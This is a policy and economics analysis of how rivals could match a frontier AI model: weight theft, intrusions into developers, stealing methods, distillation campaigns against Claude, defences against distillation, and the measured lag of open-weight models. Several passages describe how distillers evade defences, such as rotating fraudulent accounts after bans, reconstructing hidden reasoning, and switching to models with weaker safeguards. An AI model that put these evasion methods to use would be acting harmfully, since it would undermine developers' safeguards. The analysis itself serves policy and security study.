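The other incident was an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral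 of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Either way, the intruders reached office systems, not the machines that hold the models.

Unauthorised people have also used a closed model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if the contractors had stolen the weights.

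The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A state that stole a model would try to hide the theft, and the developer might not notice it or might prefer to keep quiet. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a broader rule that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This would make the public record more informative, but only about thefts that developers detect.

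### Stealing the method instead

A thief might gain more by stealing training methods than by stealing a model's weights. Stolen weights save the whole cost of one training run, but the developer will soon replace that model. A training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. If a stolen technique cut the computing needed for a given result by a third, it would save the thief about $330 million on a $1 billion run, and a similar share of the cost of later runs until a better technique replaced it. The thief would still have to pay for the rest of the run and employ people who could make the technique work.

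Methods are also harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that substantially improve AI systems. A company can keep its weights in a few protected places, but its insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to give one away, so a recording device in a conference room could do commercial damage even if the model itself stays secure.

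Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 kinds of attack and define five levels of protection. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The two highest may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel, remote work and communication, and some of these measures could take years to prepare. Their main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. But researchers make progress by talking to each other, so dividing knowledge and limiting communication could slow a company enough that it loses the lead it was trying to protect.

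OpenAI has already lost some knowledge of this kind. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its AI designs from an employees' online forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Employees also carry knowledge to rivals lawfully when they change jobs. The law protects specific secrets but lets people use their general skill, and the line between the two is often hard to draw. Because methods already spread between companies this way, theft only speeds up the process, and its effect on profits is hard to measure.

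### Does AI make theft cheaper?

RAND's 2024 levels classify attackers by their people, time and money, and AI could reduce the need for all three. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders, and had extra starting access because of a setup error. The result suggests that much weaker attackers may soon be able to do some work that once took a skilled team months, though it doesn't show that a frontier model's weights could be stolen for $168.

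Real attackers are already using such tools. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI lets intruders attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources. In December US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If the suspicion is right, some of the hackers most dangerous to AI companies already have such tools.

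Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic initially withheld Claude Mythos 5 from general release and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. It also plans to keep central records of all its important development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. However, Eric Rescorla (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

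AI developers are better placed than most targets to defend themselves, because they have their newest models before anyone else does. They also know their own systems and have permission to search them for flaws. But repairing those flaws takes time, some repairs depend on suppliers, and AI does little to stop an employee with legitimate access from taking a bribe. For the next few years, AI seems more likely to make theft cheaper than to make it harder, especially for criminals and small states that could not afford to try before.

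### What a thief could do with the weights

A government could get great value from a stolen model without selling its answers, by using it for espionage, weapons research or attacks on other computer systems. Secrecy would make the model more useful. ABC News reported in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) that in December 2026, unreleased models from the two companies found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect online data. An intelligence service that stole such a model would want to read other people's messages before they changed their encryption. The theft might be a disaster for security, but the developer would keep all its customers and could still earn a windfall.

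A company that wants to sell a stolen model has to advertise it, which makes the theft easier for the owner to detect. The original developer could compare the two models' answers and look for shared quirks or a watermark. If it found a match, American trade-secret law would let it seek damages and a court order to stop the sales. Cloud companies and large customers that knew where the model came from could also face claims, so many would stay away. The seller would also need enough computing power to run the model for its customers.

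These risks are smaller in a country whose courts would not help the owner. A company there might sell a stolen model openly, but the original developer may have few sales there to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Even if a signatory with profits of 2% of GWP lost a tenth of them to a stolen copy sold in such places, it would owe only about a fifth less under the Windfall Clause.

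Anonymous publication could do more commercial harm, because nobody would need to trust or pay the thief. Private users and small hosting companies could run the model, and suing them all would be impractical. The largest cloud companies and most big businesses would still have good reason to avoid it, so the original developer would keep many of its most valuable customers. The thief also could not leak the developer's next model without continued access, and such access would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

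A company could also keep a stolen model private and use it to generate training data for its own model. Buyers would then see only a new product with different weights, and the original developer would have to prove where the new model's abilities came from.

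## Can rivals copy a model by training on its answers?

A rival can learn from a model without stealing it by buying its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Secrecy gives little protection against this, because customers must see the answers they pay for even if the developer hides the model's weights. A company on its way to a windfall would probably be selling an enormous number of answers.

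### How distillation works

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the rival's model the student. The rival first chooses prompts in the fields it cares about, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays. It then removes bad answers, which is easy when a program fails its tests but harder when a mistaken legal opinion sounds plausible. Finally, it trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

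How much the student learns from each answer depends on how much of the teacher's calculation the rival can see. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces the loss

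*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 60%, "so" 30% and "hence" 10%. A developer distilling its own model has all three numbers. A rival that buys text sees only the word the teacher produced, perhaps "therefore". It has to treat that word as the correct answer and minimise −log *q*("therefore"). This is supervised training, the same calculation developers use on text written by people. Over many samples, this loss averages out to the classic distillation loss, so the rival could in principle learn the same probabilities. But the same passage rarely comes up twice in long answers, and the rival pays for every sample.

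### What the developers and governments allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax conducted over 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

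In June, Anthropic told American senators and White House officials about a larger campaign. It said operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5.

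By September the total for Alibaba was far higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
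| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such records.

These totals are not counts of training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. If Anthropic's account is right, some customers who thought they were judging Moonshot's Kimi model were judging Claude, so their impressions may overstate what Kimi had learned.

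Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in a joint advisory (2026), also published in September. They said that distillation was the "core" of AI development at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

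China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the agencies' claims as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

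DeepSeek told the referees of a 2025 paper in *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that may have included AI-written text. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that Kimi K3, the model it released in July 2026, was trained on data from Claude.

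### How much did the students owe to their teachers?

Even if the counts are accurate, they measure how much data the rivals took, not how much it improved their models. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. None of the disclosures includes such a test on a Chinese company's model. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figure. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' work. But a company might collect a great deal of data for a small improvement, particularly when the data is cheap.

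The accusers also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and it argues that progress by Chinese developers does not prove the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. This could be true, but nobody has measured how much of the progress depends on them. White House adviser Michael Kratsios was more careful in April, saying that distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

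The dates in the agencies' evidence on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later. Claude 3.7, for example, appeared in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. Three others came out after the period the agencies give had ended: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

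DeepSeek cannot have used any of those eight models to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both that DeepSeek published during 2025, or they may have listed every model that DeepSeek queried for any purpose. DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which were both available before V3, but the list is poor evidence about how it built the R1 that drew so much attention in January 2025.

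The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, though the timing is tight. Anthropic published its technical report on Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so data from the public version of Fable could have entered only the last stages of training. In July, before the agencies made this claim, researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3 from American models (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

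### What students learn in experiments

Early experiments suggested that a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's answers mostly learned to sound like the teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the students hardly improved on tasks that the training data barely covered. The researchers concluded that a rival would do better to build a stronger base model, the general model that a developer trains first and then refines. Small models can still show this pattern. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), training on a teacher's answers changed a student's opening phrases and expressions of doubt but not its underlying ability.

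More recent experiments involve reasoning, and their results are more favourable to the copier. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and students trained with both did best.

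Distillation let a student solve more problems when it had many attempts at each, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to succeed on the first attempt. A rival can therefore train a student on the teacher's answers until it can sometimes solve difficult problems, then use its own reinforcement learning to make the student solve them more reliably.

Hiding a model's full reasoning, as the best-known developers do, matters less than one might expect. Javaheri and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose customers see only summaries of the models' reasoning. They used a weak model to expand the summaries into approximate reasoning, then trained small student models on the result. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full hidden reasoning.

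*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a related experiment with GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model that showed its answers but not its reasoning. A separate model wrote plausible reasoning for each answer. Student models trained on both the answers and this reasoning scored 8.9 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than those trained on the answers alone. They scored 6.4 points higher on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reconstructed reasoning could help train the students even if it didn't match Luna's actual reasoning.

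These experiments fall far short of copying a frontier model. Javaheri and colleagues could apply both methods only to students with at most 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical answer, which makes reinforcement learning cheap. Business advice and medical judgments are harder to check, so a rival may find those abilities harder to improve after distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also concentrated on mathematics. It found that students gained meaningful ability even from the summaries that commercial frontier models provide.

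### Errors over long tasks

Imitation also becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. A student learns from situations that the teacher reached, but once the student makes a mistake of its own, it may face a situation that the teacher never showed it how to handle. Taboga gives a simple formula for this. If the student has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure in *T* steps is

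1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup>.

With ε = 1% and *T* = 100, the chance that the student departs from the teacher's path at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Over ten steps it is just under 10%. A student that looks nearly perfect on short test questions could therefore fail at much of the long, unsupervised work that customers would pay most for.

The student may still succeed after a departure, either by finding another good route or by correcting its mistake. If it corrected nine departures in ten, the rate of uncorrected ones would fall to 0.1% a step, and the chance of at least one uncorrected departure in 100 steps would fall to about 10%. Reinforcement learning can teach this kind of recovery because the student practises on situations that its own actions produce. Taboga's argument therefore applies most strongly to a rival that relies on imitation alone.

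A rival can also use the teacher in this later training. According to Anthropic's February disclosure, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to guide reinforcement learning. In September, Anthropic said that Alibaba had used Claude to help build practice environments for training Alibaba's own models. Neither use requires the student to imitate Claude's answers, so compounding errors do not limit them in the same way.

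Reinforcement learning still takes computing power, and the student needs a base model strong enough to benefit from the training. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the rival can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. Distillation therefore helps a company that already trains large models far more than one starting from nothing.

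### Can developers prevent it?

A developer can try to find the accounts being used to copy its model. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. That is more than a person would type, but a business that has built Claude into its software could easily send that many, so Anthropic looks for links between accounts, such as shared reselling networks, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had collected millions of answers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

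Another approach is to change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less. Javaheri and colleagues tested a method called antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher model's choice of words to harm any student model trained on its answers. They tried it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Few customers would accept even a 10% loss. All three strengths harmed the student at first, but after reinforcement learning, the students of the two less damaged teachers had almost caught up with the student of an unprotected teacher. The strongest version did lasting harm, mainly because it had made the teacher so bad.

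Tests that leave out reinforcement learning can also overstate how well defences work if they assume that the student model gives every answer equal weight. Allouah and colleagues instead trained students to give more weight to the most useful answers. Against the best existing defences, these students' accuracy was about 50% higher than with equal weighting.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering only the answers to suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, but it works only if the developer can identify the distillers. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also say the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect in order to detect such defences.

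Refusing to answer has worked in at least one case. Anthropic blocks Fable from answering many cybersecurity questions, and it says that Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's abilities in that field. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. One developer's refusals therefore protect an ability only if its competitors also refuse. A developer can refuse most questions about hacking, but it can't refuse the work it does for a great many customers, which is where a windfall would have to come from.

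### What a campaign costs

Anthropic has not published the number of tokens in these campaigns, so any estimate of their cost has to assume how long the exchanges were. If a campaign has *N* exchanges, each with *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, and the prices per million input and output tokens are *a* and *b*, it costs *N* × (*aI* + *bO*) / 1,000,000. Taboga lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These prices can stand in for those of the Opus models that Alibaba used.

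An exchange with 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would cost six cents. At that rate, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would cost about $1 million, and Alibaba's 151 million about $9 million. Programming work often involves much longer inputs. With 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output per exchange, Alibaba's total would be $34 million. The companies may have paid less, since Anthropic says that fraudulent accounts often used stolen cards and login details, and the agencies say that developers shared bulk subscriptions.

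Epoch AI projects that a frontier training run could cost $1 billion by 2027, so even the higher estimate is only 3.4% of that. Training on the answers might cost even less. If each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens, Alibaba's campaign would have produced about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At that rate, training a model like V3 on one pass through the answers would cost a little over $100,000, though a larger model would cost more.

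Developers can't realistically raise prices enough to stop this. If an exchange costs six cents at list price, Anthropic would have to charge about 110 times as much for 151 million exchanges to cost as much as a $1 billion training run. If it can identify suspected distillers to charge them more, it can ban them instead.

But none of these sums includes the base model, the reinforcement learning or the computers needed to serve customers. Suppose a rival spends $300 million on its own training and $9 million on a teacher's answers. It has spent 31% of the cost of a $1 billion run, nearly all of it on work it had to do itself. Distillation might have saved it $50 million or $500 million, depending on how good the student would have been without the teacher, and no public evidence settles that. Only companies that can already train large models can make that saving. There are few of them,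 but under the Windfall Function a single equal rival can wipe out most of the donation.

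## How soon can others train or release an equal model?

A rival can match a model by waiting, even without stealing it or training on its answers. Chips deliver more calculations per dollar each year, and researchers find training methods that need fewer calculations. Competitors also learn from each published result that something can be done, which saves them from paying for ideas that fail.

The value of knowing that something is possible is hard to measure, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), several other developers built their own within months,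 some with several times less computing power.

### What it costs to catch up

If a model cost *C*₀ to train when it came out, the cost of matching it *t* months later is roughly

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>,

where *h* is the number of months in which the cost halves. Goldstein and Salib take *h* to be eight months. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and put the plausible range at about 5 to 14 months. A newer figure from a single company is close to it. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Moonshot had released K2 a year earlier, so its gain corresponds to a halving time of about nine months.

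Both figures reflect only better methods. If chips also doubled their calculations per dollar every 30 months, the two rates would add (1/*h* = 1/8 + 1/30) and *h* would fall to 6.3 months. The table uses *h* = 8 months and starts with a model that cost $1 billion. For the frontier, it uses a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, which Ben Cottier and colleagues found.

| Months after release | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of a new frontier model | First cost as a share of the second |
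|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 6 | $595 million | $1.5 billion | 38% |
| 12 | $354 million | $2.4 billion | 15% |
| 24 | $125 million | $5.8 billion | 2% |

The copying objection depends on a substitute costing a small fraction of the original. On this trend, a rival that waits six months still pays about 60% of the original cost, and it takes two years for the cost to fall to an eighth. A cheap copy after six months therefore requires more than the general trend, such as distillation or unusually good engineering.

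The last column shows what a company pays to stay a fixed time behind the leader. A developer that always trains a model matching the best one from six months earlier spends 38% as much as the leader. Its spending also grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, even though matching any particular model gets cheaper over time.

Better methods also help the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer achieve more on the same budget. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for training. A follower with $500 million can now match the old frontier by training a model that used to cost $1 billion, but a leader with $1 billion can move past it by training one that used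 to cost $2 billion.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the developers with the least computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If both sides adopt the same improvement, that ratio doesn't change. Some improvements favour the richer side, because they save proportionally more in larger training runs. Each side also learns from the other, especially when the follower publishes its methods. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

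On the table's assumptions, the last column falls to 10% after about 14 months, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about 14 months behind. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce a tenfold disadvantage by "several times". If the disadvantage fell to threefold, the lag would be about seven months. These estimates are rough because companies divide their computing power differently between training, experiments and customers.

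### The case for fast followers

Goldstein and Salib expect followers to do better than this and keep turning frontier abilities into commodities about six months after they appear. They base this on falling costs and on how models improve with size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law of its training computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. With a tenth of the computation, the error is only 12% larger (10<sup>0.05</sup> ≈ 1.12). Halving the error takes about a million times as much computation (2<sup>20</sup>). A follower can therefore spend much less than the leader and still build a model that comes close.

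Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on a much better model. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now reproduce a V3-level model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. This is a good reply for V3, but a follower needs new research to match each new frontier model. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

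V3 also came later than Goldstein and Salib suggest. They place it "just a year after GPT-4's release", but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 21 months later. With an eight-month halving time, a training cost of $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million over that period. DeepSeek's figure implies a halving time of about five months. That is impressive, but the example shows how cheap a model became after nearly two years, rather than after six months.

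GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a better example for their case. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, DeepSeek's V3 scores 133 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, though the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek caught up with GPT-4o in about seven months at most. Such models also get cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

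The weak point in the power-law argument is that customers don't pay for accuracy in predicting text. A model with slightly lower error may be able to finish a job that another model can't. Testing whether followers produce real substitutes therefore requires trying their models on actual jobs.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The gap would have been six months if they had required the open-weight model to score higher than the earlier model.

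This matches Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months and looks like good evidence for them, but Epoch AI gives two reasons why it may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their most capable models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put V4 about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

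*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>).

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results and converted each model's ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by more than 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

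DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
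| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 32% |

V4 comes close on the first three tests, which are public and widely used. It does far worse on the private PortBench, on puzzles that few outsiders have seen, and on the hacking exercises, which CAISI developed. DeepSeek may have trained more for the familiar tests. Some of those tests are also too easy to show a difference. When the best model scores 100%, a model that scores 97% could be slightly worse or far worse. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not choose them to make V4 look bad.

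No fixed set of tests works well for long. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all past models against a single set is a mistake. The results can also be mixed within one company's list. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

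Followers are further behind in some fields than in others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In August, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best of them. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, which requires spatial reasoning.

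The measured gap also depends on whether one compares countries or licences. Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap between open-weight and closed models was three months from January 2023 to October 2025. This gap is presumably smaller partly because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models of those years.

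A gap of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that a closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had since reached 60. For a developer's profits, the nine points probably matter more than the 3.4 months, because customers pay extra for what the older models can't do. The four-month gap that Epoch AI reported in the spring corresponded to eight points on Epoch's own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

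It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a trend line on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. Across all 18 of the company's benchmarks that Dborin examined, the average gap had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. When December 3 came, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

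Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. It compares the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models did, which put the open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. But task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would draw level in about 11 months, though Dborin's trend line is a reason not to rely on that projection.

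The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore that followers lag by about three months on broad public tests and six to eight on harder or less familiar work. This supports Goldstein and Salib on timing. It gives less support to the idea that a follower's model is an equal substitute by then, because the largest differences appear on long and difficult tasks, where a windfall would be easiest to earn.

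### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI's first version of o1. The two models were roughly level on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for V3, R1's base model, and the reinforcement learning that followed added $294,000. The total is about 7% of the $79 million that Stanford's AI Index estimated for GPT-4, and 3.5% of its estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Part of the saving came from a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at a time.

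Taboga notes that later analyses questioned these figures, which again leave out earlier research. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) misleadingly compares R1's cost with a 2024 projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that frontier training would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan concludes that DeepSeek trained R1 for about a thousandth of the projected cost, and that expensive training no longer protects the leaders. But Amodei was projecting the cost of future frontier models, whereas R1 matched one that already existed. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computation that o1 did, though its number for o1 is a guess. Even a tenth would be a large saving, but DeepSeek was following o1, so the estimate doesn't show what it would have cost DeepSeek to reach that level first.

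R1's price is stronger evidence for the copying objection. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about 96% less than the $15 and $60 OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Taboga points out that because anyone could download the weights, the cost of renting chips limited what any seller could charge for R1. This is the mechanism the objection describes, and it applied to a model that had been close to the frontier months earlier. But R1's price does not show how much the leaders lost. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

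Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and beat both in a test of designing web pages and other user interfaces. Interconnects judged that the gap, previously put at a disputed six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

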